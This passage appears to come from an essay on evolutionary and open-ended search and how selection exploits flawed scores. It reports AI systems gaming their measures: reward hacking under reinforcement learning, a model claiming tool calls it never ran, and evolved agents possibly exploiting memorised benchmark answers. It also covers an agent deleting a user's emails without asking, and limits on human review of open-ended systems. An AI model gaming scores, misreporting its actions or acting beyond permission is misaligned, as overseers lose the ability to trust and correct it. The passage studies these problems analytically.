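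The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of selection to coding agents. It is named after a theoretical machine that would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the system tests each change on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring.

1. An archive starts with one agent. The agent consists of a language model, whose weights never change, and code that gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.
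2. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few children but gives every agent some chance.
3. The parent analyses the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks. Agents that can still edit code go on to 50 more, and the strongest agents in the SWE-bench experiment to 200 in total.
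5. Every new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system discards the rest.

The archive matters because improvement is not steady. In the lineage that led to the best agent on SWE-bench, scores twice fell below a parent's before rising above those of all earlier agents. Keeping only the latest working agent gave a worse final result.

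Over 80 rounds, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agents could edit files more precisely, make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best.

The Polyglot experiment also shows how selection inflates a score. The system used at most 50 tasks during the search, and the score on those tasks rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, a gain of 24 points. On the full benchmark, the gain was 16.5 points. Some of the difference may be chance, since the agent with the highest score on 50 tasks probably owes part of that score to luck. Some may be because the agent specialised in those tasks.

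Most of the improvement seems to have been real, since tricks that worked only on the original tests would not have carried over so well to another benchmark and a newer model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which the search had never used, about twice the starting agent's score. With a newer underlying model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%.

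These transfer tests still measure coding. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks leave out properties such as safety and robustness, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment over generations. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. The researchers found no evidence of malicious behaviour in these runs.

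They also made a preliminary attempt to use the system to correct invented tool use, a known fault of language models in which a model reports using a tool that it never ran. Here the score was itself meant to measure a safety problem. In one line of agents, the score rose while the fault remained. A score for honesty about tools is still a stand-in, because it counts only the invented tool use that the checking procedure can detect.

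The coding score has since proved to be a flawed measure too. The researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that experts had screened. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting results on it. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could also reproduce the original solution or specific wording for some problems, which showed that the model had been trained on them.

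A test that requires a name the task description never mentions favours agents that remember the answer over agents that solve the problem. This doesn't invalidate the Darwin Gödel Machine's results, because the starting agent and the evolved agent used the same frozen model and so had access to any solutions it remembered. But the evolved code may have been better at getting the model to recall them, and the scores alone cannot show how much of the gain came from that.

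### Repairing the score after each failure

Most of these cases ended with a fix, and an optimist could take them as evidence that misspecified fitness is a temporary problem. Sims obtained creatures that walked. GenProg's users closed the loopholes and eventually obtained improved programs. In another experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, simulated animals had to learn which foods were poisonous, but food and poison always alternated, so the networks that evolved ignored what they were offered and alternated between eating and refusing. Presenting the items in random order solved the problem. Muir's change from scoring hens to scoring families was also a very successful fix.

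Other repairs exposed another flaw, as the carbon physicists discovered. Building on Sims's work, Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far their initially lowest block rose from the ground. The winners were then top-heavy poles that kicked off, fell head first and swung their feet into the air, which improved the recorded jump nearly tenfold. Organisms that hid their abilities during a test also survived the first attempt to stop them.

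Coding benchmarks have gone through a similar series of repairs. Experts reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500 for the Verified version. When that failed, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of the replacement's tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some tests rejected correct work, while others covered so little that incomplete work could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

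Someone has to notice an exploit before the flaw behind it can be repaired. Krcah's somersaulting poles were easy to spot once he watched them, and any physicist would see that atoms stacked on a single point are absurd. Exploits that resemble good work are harder to catch. Suppose an evaluator has ten exploitable flaws and reviewers independently recognise the exploit of each one 90% of the time. The chance that they catch all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Repairs also remove the exploits that people recognise, which leaves the search to select from those they miss.

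Whether repair is adequate therefore depends on the setting. In a simulation, failures do little harm and researchers can inspect the winner before using it. Better tools also help, and OpenAI notes that AI models now make flaws in benchmarks much easier to find. Repair is a weaker safeguard where the harm is rare, slow to appear or outside what the reviewers examine. The hen breeders could see the failure in the number of dead birds, but that sign was absent from the single-bird cages where they measured productivity.

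### Evolution strategies compared with reinforcement learning

Another reply to worries about evolution is that reinforcement learning may be worse. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with both reinforcement learning and evolution strategies, and reported that reinforcement learning was more prone to reward hacking.

Their test task was to give short answers, and the reward depended only on the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. "Red" is a perfect answer to a request for a primary color, but any three characters would earn the same reward. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights using evolution strategies and, separately, GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and makes the higher-reward ones more likely.

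GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when there was little or no penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. A larger penalty prevented this. Evolution strategies showed no reward hacking even without such a penalty, and achieved similar or higher rewards.

Qiu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Evolution strategies test many slightly altered copies of the model and move towards the region where the average reward is high. Suppose a hack earns 10 points at one exact setting of the weights and nothing nearby, while honest answers earn 5 points throughout a region. If only one of ten copies hits the exact setting, the hack averages 1 point across the ten, while the honest behaviour averages 5. Reinforcement learning also makes random choices at every word or symbol, which creates many chances of hitting one that earns a high reward. The researchers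 say their account still lacks direct evidence.

The explanation does not rule out exploits that survive small changes to the model. If a model learns to delete the target files, and slightly altered copies of it delete them too, they all get the full score. The explanation also does not apply to all evolutionary search. GenProg's patches and Sims's creatures evolved by selection among separate candidates, where an exploit can spread from a single individual. The experiment covered only one task and one model.

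*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) later repeated part of the comparison with reinforcement learning, using two smaller models on four mathematics and reasoning tasks. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did better in seven of eight comparisons, usually by a few points. Both teams tested the smallest Llama model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Their results with evolution strategies were similar, at 16.8% for Qiu's team and 15.2% for Abdi's. With GRPO, Qiu's team reached at most 14.5% and Abdi's 37.6%, so the disagreement on this model comes almost entirely from how well GRPO worked. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in software, settings or evaluation may be the cause. A weak reinforcement learning setup could also have affected the test of reward hacking.

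Both this study and *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, which compared the two methods on a model with 4 billion weights, found that evolution strategies can change abilities the reward does not cover, though neither retested reward hacking. In Abdi's experiment, the model made no noticeable progress on the arithmetic puzzle after about 200 steps, but further training kept lowering its score on an unrelated test of common sense, which ended about 10% below its best. That score stayed stable with GRPO.

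*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* traces this to a random walk. Moving the weights in most directions hardly affects the reward, so the noise added at each step accumulates in those directions uncorrected. The expected distance moved in these directions is the square root of α²dT/N, where α is the step size, d the number of weights, T the number of steps and N the number of copies per step. With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion and N = 30, the formula gives about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0, so random drift accounts for nearly all the movement. GRPO reached similar accuracy after moving only 1.0 and 1.8.

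The practical harm was modest and uneven. After training on four tasks in turn, the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On an instruction-following test, its score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Relative to the change on the trained task, performance on other tasks drifted 2.3 times as much on average with evolution strategies as with GRPO, but the drift varied greatly between runs. In the terms of the Price equation, these other abilities could change even if their covariance with the reward were close to zero, because each step altered the weights in ways that the reward did not correct.

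## Searching for novelty in place of a target

The searches described so far had a target, even where designers could measure it only through a stand-in. Some researchers drop the target and instead select candidates because they differ from earlier ones, or build systems meant to keep inventing things indefinitely. This helps when nobody can write a score for the quality they want, but it also removes the main way to specify what the search should produce.

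### Why researchers drop the target

A score for closeness to a goal can steer a search away from that goal, as the robot stuck behind a wall beside its lamp showed. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) calls the intermediate designs on the way to a goal stepping stones, and argues that they become harder to identify in advance as the goal becomes more ambitious. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) hypothesizes that most ambitious goals have this problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps low-scoring agents in its archive for a similar reason, since the lineage of its best agent had to pass through some of them.

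### How novelty search works

Novelty search is an ordinary evolutionary loop with a different score.

1. The program runs each candidate and records a short description of its behaviour, such as the place where a robot stopped.
2. It compares this description with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates.
3. It scores the candidate by how far away its nearest neighbours are, and breeds from the highest scorers.
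4. If the candidate's novelty exceeds a threshold, it joins the archive.

*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) gives the score of a candidate x as

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(b(x), b(vᵢ))

where b(x) is the description of its behaviour and v₁ to vₖ are the k candidates whose behaviour is closest to it. The archive discourages the search from returning to places it has already left.

Suppose a robot has to reach a lamp, and a wall 10 metres down a corridor blocks the direct route. Earlier robots stopped 8, 9, 9 and 10 metres along. With k = 2, a new robot that stops at 9.5 metres has a novelty of 0.5. A robot that stops at 2 metres, beside a side door, has a novelty of (6 + 7) / 2 = 6.5. The first robot would score higher on closeness to the lamp, but novelty search breeds from the second, whose descendants may go through the door. Once several robots have stopped near the door,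 new robots that stop there have low novelty too.

### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. Both main mazes had dead ends close to the goal. One version of the search rewarded robots for stopping near the goal. Another rewarded them for stopping where no earlier robot had, and a third chose parents at random. A run succeeded if a robot finished within five units of the goal.

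| Basis of selection | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | Not tested |

Lehman and Stanley report three successful runs in one place and four in another for the search for closeness on the hard maze, but by either count the search did no better than chance. On the medium maze, novelty search took about 18,000 evaluations on average and the search for closeness about 56,000.

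The last column shows how much the walls had helped. With two of them removed, a robot could keep earning novelty indefinitely by heading in slightly different directions across the empty space outside, without learning anything about mazes. Harder mazes also reduced the success rate. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports that when other researchers tried novelty search on four enclosed mazes, the number of successful runs fell from 49 on the medium maze to 48, 39 and then 24 on the hardest.

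Novelty search also needs someone to decide which differences in behaviour count, so designers use their knowledge of the problem to choose a description of behaviour instead of a score. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by where it stopped because the goal was a place. The method still worked after many changes to this description. Recording 200 points along the route made no significant difference, and a grid that distinguished only four areas of the maze still led to solutions. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, so that robots in quite different places could count as identical, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

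In a second experiment, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for those selected on distance. Early controllers all fall over, and selection on distance favours the ones that fall furthest. Novelty search rewards each new way of falling, and eventually the easiest way to do something new is to take a few steps.

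Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty is simply better than a target. Novelty search does not refine a solution once it has found one, and somebody still has to check each candidate to know when to stop. It also does not penalise harm. If the description of a household robot's behaviour includes breakages, the first robot to smash a vase gets a high score for it; otherwise, the breakage does not affect the score.

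### Picbreeder

Picbreeder is a website for interactive evolution, where visitors breed pictures by choosing the ones they like. A small network of mathematical functions produces each picture. Anyone can publish a result for others to continue from, so a lineage can run for much longer than one person would have the patience to continue it.

One of the best-known pictures, the Skull, took 74 generations to evolve. Its ancestors resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the visitors who bred them were not trying to make a skull. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether a search aimed at the Skull could find it again. They made each of six Picbreeder images a target, using the same software and the same kind of network but replacing the visitors' choices with a score for resemblance to the target.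 Each run had 150 pictures per generation and lasted up to 30,000 generations.

| Picture | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs with the picture as target |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 |

A failed run examined 4.5 million pictures, while the Skull's lineage had needed about 1,100, at 15 per generation. To check that the score itself worked, Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure for the simplest picture and let only the strengths of its five connections evolve. Nineteen of 20 runs succeeded. They think the problem is that the Eye's early ancestors look nothing like an eye, so a more exact score for resemblance would make the search even more likely to discard them.

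The experiment is good evidence that resemblance to a target can be a poor guide. It is weaker evidence of how well a search without a target performs, because Woolley and Stanley chose the six pictures after visitors had found them. They acknowledge that breeding the Skull again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. A fair comparison would be between the chances of reaching a skull with and without aiming for one, and both are tiny. Picbreeder reliably produces interesting pictures of some kind. That suits an art site, but it is little help to someone who needs a particular behaviour, such as a robot being gentle with cats.

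### MAP-Elites, POET and OMNI

Later methods try to produce variety that is also useful. MAP-Elites divides the possible behaviours or designs into niches and keeps the best candidate found so far in each. If the niches for a walking robot are combinations of height and weight, a tall, light robot competes only with other tall, light robots. Its children may fall into other niches and replace the robots there if they score higher. The method still needs a score to pick the best candidate in each niche, so a flawed score can fill every niche with candidates that exploit the flaw.

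*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) describes POET, a program that evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that have to cross them. Each agent trains on its own course while the program mutates the courses, looks for ones that challenge the agents in different ways, and occasionally moves agents to other courses. Some agents eventually cross courses that direct training on those courses cannot solve. Progress stops when the agents can handle every kind of terrain that the course encoding can describe.

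A system that invents its own tasks can also keep inventing trivial ones, such as stacking three blocks, then four, then five. *OMNI* (2023) addresses this by using a language model to pick out the interesting tasks from those that can be learned. The reasoning is that a model trained on a great deal of human writing has absorbed what people find worthwhile. In a later version, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a model writes new tasks as program code, and a further check compares each one with the most similar tasks in the archive to determine whether it adds anything interesting.

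Using a model of what interests people to guide the search reintroduces an evaluator, with the problems of a trained judge. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that such a model may not match people's values and may let through work that is novel but uninformative, misleading or repetitive.

### A definition of open-endedness

Open-ended search is hard to discuss without a way of telling it apart from mere noise. Hughes and colleagues define a system as open-ended for a given observer if its products are both novel and learnable to that observer. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products, and let E denote the average over chance. The two conditions are

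**Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

**Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that, for an observer who has stopped watching, any future product will be followed by an even more surprising one. Learnability means that an observer who keeps watching can always predict a later product better by seeing more of the earlier ones.

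The simplest error that meets both conditions is ℓ(t, T) = T − t. After seeing 10 products, the observer has an error of 10 for the 20th product and 90 for the 100th. After seeing 90, its error for the 100th is 10.

Hughes and colleagues describe two televisions that the definition of open-endedness excludes. One shows random static, which is learnable at first, but once the observer knows its statistics, nothing further surprises them. Someone keeps switching the other to arbitrary new channels, and each change surprises the observer, but the earlier channels do not help in predicting the next.

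Whether a system is open-ended depends on who is observing it and for how long. A stream of new aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from them, or for a being that already knows everything about aircraft. AdA, an agent that learned from a vast set of simulated tasks, kept gaining new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues therefore call it open-ended only over that period.

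Their definition also doesn't require a system to explore everything. AlphaGo, the Go program that learned partly by playing against itself, counts as open-ended for human experts because it kept finding strong moves that surprised them and that they could learn from. Other researchers later beat reimplementations of a successor program using strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. A long record of discoveries is therefore no evidence that a system has found its own weaknesses.

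### From novelty to danger

Sheth and colleagues build their case for danger on this definition. It can be set out in three steps:

1. An open-ended system will go on making things that today's observer finds harder and harder to predict.
2. Some of the things the observer cannot predict are harmful.
3. The observer therefore cannot settle today whether the system's later products will be safe.

One example is a system that makes scientific discoveries. Most of its discoveries may be benign, but one might help someone create a dangerous biological agent, and nobody can tell at the start what the system will discover.

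The first step follows from the definition, but only while the system remains open-ended, and both AdA and POET level off. It also describes an observer whose knowledge is fixed. If the error in predicting product T after seeing t products is T − t, an observer who keeps watching always faces an error of 1 for the next product. If the error is T²/t, which also meets both conditions, the error for the next product rises from about 12 for the 11th product to about 102 for the 101st. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether an attentive overseer can keep up. If people can no longer learn from the products at all, the system is no longer open-ended for them, so an argument from this definition doesn't cover that case, which could be the most dangerous one.

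Sheth and colleagues also restate novelty to mean that the observer's model gives later products a lower probability on average. This does not strictly follow, because average error and average probability can rise together. Suppose the model always gives one product a probability of 0.5, which is an average error of 0.69 on the usual logarithmic scale. It gives a later product a probability of 0.9 in nine runs out of ten and one in a trillion in the tenth. The average error rises to about 2.9, and the average probability rises to 0.81. Growing novelty can therefore mean that most products become easier to predict while a few, which may matter more for safety, become much harder to predict.

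The second step needs support from outside the definition, which does not mention harm. Sheth and colleagues accept a version of this point, noting that one cannot derive a failure of alignment from novelty and learnability alone, because doing so also requires some account of human values. Their formula defines such a failure as a product that passes today's check followed by a later product that fails it, but does not show that this will happen.

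A system could invent chess problems forever if its boards kept growing, since an ordinary board has only finitely many positions. Suppose its problems keep surprising the best solvers, who learn from each one, and nobody today can predict the millionth. The system then meets both conditions, yet it poses no serious danger. Its operators can establish this in advance, without predicting any particular problem, because every problem will be a diagram on a page. AlphaGo is a similar real case, since its surprises were all moves in a board game.

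The argument therefore needs the premise that the products can affect things people care about, in ways that nobody has bounded beforehand. They might do so by acting, as a robot or a software agent does, or through the people who use them, as a recipe for a pathogen would. They can also do so during testing. If the chess system wrote programs that generate problems, and ran each one on a computer connected to the internet, a program could do damage before anyone saw any of the problems. The candidate described earlier that deleted its own target files could also affect things during testing.

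The argument has force once reach is added, though how much depends on the system. A discovery that people can examine before anyone acts on it is less worrying than an agent whose every new behaviour takes effect at once. Sheth and colleagues cite OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that began deleting a user's emails after its software, while compressing the record of a long session, dropped an instruction to ask first. The case shows reach well but is a poor example of novelty, because the agent was carrying on with its task and had invented nothing.

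Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward at least makes high-reward behaviour more likely than low-reward behaviour. That makes behaviour somewhat easier to predict. But when Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures that walked, people could have predicted only that the scores would rise, not that the creatures would grow tall and fall over. Removing the target makes behaviour even harder to predict, though no one has yet measured how much harder.

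### Control at one remove

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that the main difficulty with open-ended search is that designers influence its products indirectly. The designer sets the incentives and surroundings for a whole system of invention, which generates the products, rather than specifying the qualities of a single product as in ordinary optimisation. The paper compares the designer's role to regulating an economy, allocating research funds or designing an online game for many players.

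Without a target, the explicit incentive becomes a guess about what will make a system creative. Biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, with no explicit reward for intelligence, and produced human intelligence among many other things. A designer who copied that incentive hoping to get intelligence would have no obvious setting to adjust if the system produced parasites instead. The original conditions are so far removed from the eventual products that even a small change to them may have effects nobody can trace. Experiments on chance and history in evolution address this problem directly.

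Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim that control is hopeless, and they give examples of both success and failure. People bred wolves into dogs, and breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Much of the difference may be that the fox breeders could see tameness and chose the parents themselves, while the people who released the toads changed one part of an ecosystem and left the rest to respond. If so, control depends less on whether a system is creative than on whether someone can still inspect its products and decide which ones have descendants.

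Tighter control can slow progress. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other. The second society would probably progress slowly, but the first might also publish better methods of making weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues leave open how to design a system between the two.

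### Ways of steering

A designer can set a minimal criterion, which is a test every candidate must pass before it may reproduce, and search for novelty among those that pass. Lehman and Stanley suggest this for tasks where nothing else limits behaviour. In the maze with missing walls, a rule that robots must finish inside the maze would remove the reward for wandering off. Sheth and colleagues propose building safety requirements into such criteria.

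A pass mark is easier to write than a complete score because it only has to exclude unacceptable behaviour. It still has to detect that behaviour, though, and a short trial would usually miss the rare fault that injures the cat. A strict pass mark also runs into the bootstrap problem, because the first candidates may all fail it.

People can guide the search by choosing the parents, changing the incentives during a run or stopping a candidate that is about to cause harm. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) combines human choice with novelty search, partly because novelty search gets lost in domains without restrictions. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, such combinations made the search more efficient in early experiments, and researchers could study whether they also make its products safer.

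Human fatigue limits this approach, as it does any interactive evolution. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model of people's preferences to make most of the choices, but such a model has the drawbacks of any trained judge. Hughes and colleagues add that overseers need to understand what they are choosing between, and that a good system would alert them to unexpected and important products. They consider it an unsolved problem to steer an open-ended system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended.

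**Finding good niches without trying bad ones.** Sometimes even one trial of a bad candidate does too much harm, as when a controller wrecks the robot. Ecoffet and colleagues propose two tests of whether a search can avoid such trials. In one, MAP-Elites must find high-scoring candidates for a list of desirable niches without ever finding one for a list of forbidden niches. In the other, simpler test, novelty search must discover as many new ways of moving as possible without ever evaluating a robot that hits a wall.

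Screening candidates for safety before running them is difficult because the judgement is least reliable for those that differ most from earlier ones, which novelty search prefers. Even a very good screen may not be enough. Novelty search needed about 35,000 evaluations to solve the hard maze. If each candidate had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being catastrophic and passing the screen anyway, a run of that length would have about a 97% chance of at least one catastrophe.

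Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping the search within a small distance of behaviour already known to be safe. This makes screening easier, but it gives up the distant discoveries that were the reason for searching without a target. Running the search in a well-isolated simulator avoids damage during the search, but it doesn't show how the chosen candidates will behave outside the simulator.

Sheth and colleagues also propose budgets for complexity or novelty, which would limit how much each product may differ from the last so that reviewers can follow the changes. A complexity budget might restrict the search less than expected, since new behaviour need not require a more complicated design. In the medium maze, the networks that novelty search found had about 25 connections on average, against 67 for those selected on closeness to the goal.

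Each mutation in POET is small, but after enough of them the obstacle courses look little like the first ones. A limit on the size of each step therefore needs to be combined with either a limit on the total distance from the starting point or periodic reviews. Simple behaviour can also be dangerous, since a very short command can delete a folder of files.

These methods work best when the designer also limits what the products of the search can affect. A designer who keeps them in a sealed simulator, and releases only those that people have examined, can use a weaker criterion or a less accurate screen. Agents that have to learn in the real world can't be confined this way.

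### Safety, speed and novelty

Sheth and colleagues claim that open-ended AI faces an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety. Speed is the rate at which a system makes new things, novelty is how original those things are, and safety is how well the system respects constraints and avoids harm. They argue that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse because of the core properties of open-ended search.

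The paper does not derive this claim from those properties. Its formal definitions include novelty but no measure of speed, and no equation connects the three quantities. Its only evidence is the example of OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch. OpenClaw's public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. Sheth and colleagues conclude that capability may grow faster than safety measures mature. That is plausible, but without a comparable registry that grew slowly, the figures cannot show that speed caused the vulnerabilities. The number of users also doesn't measure how fast a system invents things.

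The strict claim also has counterexamples. Doubling the number of computers that run the chess system would make it faster and could let it find more original problems, without making it less safe. Better isolation can make a badly isolated system safer without changing its speed or novelty. A real trade-off could appear only after designers had made every improvement to one of these properties that doesn't worsen another.

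It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a shortage of review can force operators to choose between speed, novelty and thorough checking. Suppose ten reviewers each work eight hours a day, and checking a design takes half an hour if it is familiar and four hours if it is not. Together they can check 160 familiar designs a day or 20 unfamiliar ones. If the system produces 100 unfamiliar designs a day, its operators have to slow it down, accept less novelty or release 80 designs unchecked. This is a three-way trade-off of the kind Sheth and colleagues describe, but more review capacity would remove it. Fifty reviewers could check all 100 designs each day, and so could the original ten if a reliable tool cut the checking time to 48 minutes per design.

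*What If AI Never Stops Learning?* (2026), a summary of the work from one author's institute, ELLIS Institute Tübingen, makes the point more cautiously, saying that constraining a system too tightly may limit its creativity. Sheth and colleagues recommend that designers state openly how they balance the three aims, with more freedom for art and games and more caution in medicine or robotics. That advice is sound even if a system can achieve all three aims at once.

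## Why the course and the products of evolution are hard to predict

People who call evolution unpredictable may be making any of four claims:

- **Chance:** two runs with the same start and the same rules can end differently.
- **History:** an early accident can make a later outcome much more or less likely.
- **No shortcut:** the only way to learn what a run will produce is to run it.
- **Opacity:** no one can explain how the finished product works.

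These sources of unpredictability can occur separately. Coin tosses vary by chance, but earlier tosses don't affect later ones. A long calculation may have no shortcut even though it gives the same answer every time. The remedies also differ. A designer can repeat a run to see how much the results vary, or restart it from saved copies to find out when its outcome was settled, but neither test shows how the product works.

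Chance events early in a process can largely fix its result, as a simple game shows. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Suppose one urn has reached 70 red balls and 30 blue ones, and many players continue from copies of it. Most of them will end with between 65% and 75% red.

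Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running an open-ended search for a fixed time, splitting it into independent runs with different random numbers, and measuring how far the runs diverge. Biologists have already done similar experiments with bacteria.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988, Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day, researchers transfer 1% of each population to fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold. They freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews the first 65,000 generations. Since the populations had the same ancestor and live in the same conditions, the differences between them come from random mutations and chance in which bacteria survive.

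The populations evolved alike in many respects. All 12 now grow faster, have larger cells and are much fitter than their ancestor in these conditions. Many of their beneficial mutations are in the same genes, though rarely at the same position. The general prediction that the bacteria would get better at living on glucose, their food in the experiment, would have been correct for all 12.

The populations differed much more in abilities that selection did not act on. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) cites measurements taken after 2,000 generations. Changes in fitness varied about a hundred times as much between populations when they were tested on maltose and lactose, which were absent from the experiment, as when they were tested on glucose, the sugar they had evolved on. Similarly, ten runs of an evolutionary search could produce household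 robots that clean equally well but treat the cat very differently.

Selection can also erase such differences. Researchers took a clone from each population after 2,000 generations, started three new populations from each clone and fed them maltose instead of glucose. Fitness differed greatly among the 36 new populations at first but became similar within 1,000 generations.

### Replaying the evolution of citrate use

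The medium also contains citrate, at about 12 times the concentration of glucose. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present. One population evolved this ability after about 31,000 generations and later grew several times larger. When its culture turned unusually cloudy in January 2003, the laboratory suspected contamination, discarded the population without firm evidence, and later restarted it from a frozen sample. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that after 30 years it was still the only one of the 12 populations to use citrate.

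The ability might have depended on chance alone, if it needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time in any population. Or it might also have depended on history, if earlier mutations had prepared this population for it.

To test whether one rare mutation was enough for the bacteria to use citrate, Blount and his co-workers revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's past and let them evolve again, thousands of times in all. If it was enough, the starting point should not have mattered. But citrate use evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. The team found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or 9 trillion cells from clones of the first 15,000 generations.

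The replays are strong evidence that the evolution of citrate use depended on earlier mutations. But those mutations only raised the odds from practically zero to very low. Even bacteria that had them rarely evolved citrate use, and which ones did was still a matter of chance.

Blount and colleagues describe later work showing that the trait's usefulness changed over time. It would have been slightly beneficial in the ancestor, but mutants that were rapidly getting better at using glucose would have outcompeted any citrate users. Adaptation to glucose then made the trait harmful. Further mutations made it slightly beneficial again, and by then competition had eased enough for citrate users to survive and improve. A researcher who had measured the trait's value only while it was harmful would have expected selection to keep removing it.

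Replays of another of the 12 populations show that current fitness can be a poor predictor of later success. One lineage was less fit than another early on but eventually replaced it, because it was more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations. A search that kept only the highest scorers at that early stage would have discarded the lineage that later prevailed.

Blount and colleagues also surveyed 51 evolution experiments on 17 species. Closely related populations often evolved similar overall fitness in the same conditions, but their traits, and especially their genes, diverged more. History had stronger effects when populations had evolved apart for longer or in more different environments. Blount and colleagues chose the studies for their variety, so the survey does not show how repeatable evolution is in general. In *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially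 structured environment*, Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025) found that history can also restrict the variety that evolves in *E. coli*.

An outcome can depend on history and still be predictable. If mutation B is useful only after mutation A, but nearly every population acquires A, then B is still easy to predict. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that the bacteria evolved in very similar ways, even though the value of a mutation frequently depended on earlier ones.

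### Complex functions in Avida

Avida is software in which small programs copy themselves and compete for processing time. Copying errors supply the mutations, and the computer can record every one. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to study the evolution of a complicated ability called EQU. A program with this ability can compare two 32-bit strings and mark every position where they agree.

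Each run began with 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but could not perform any logic functions. Programs that evolved a rewarded function ran faster and so left more copies. The standard setup rewarded nine functions. The simplest doubled a program's speed, and EQU, the hardest, multiplied it by 32.

| Functions rewarded | Runs that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
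| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

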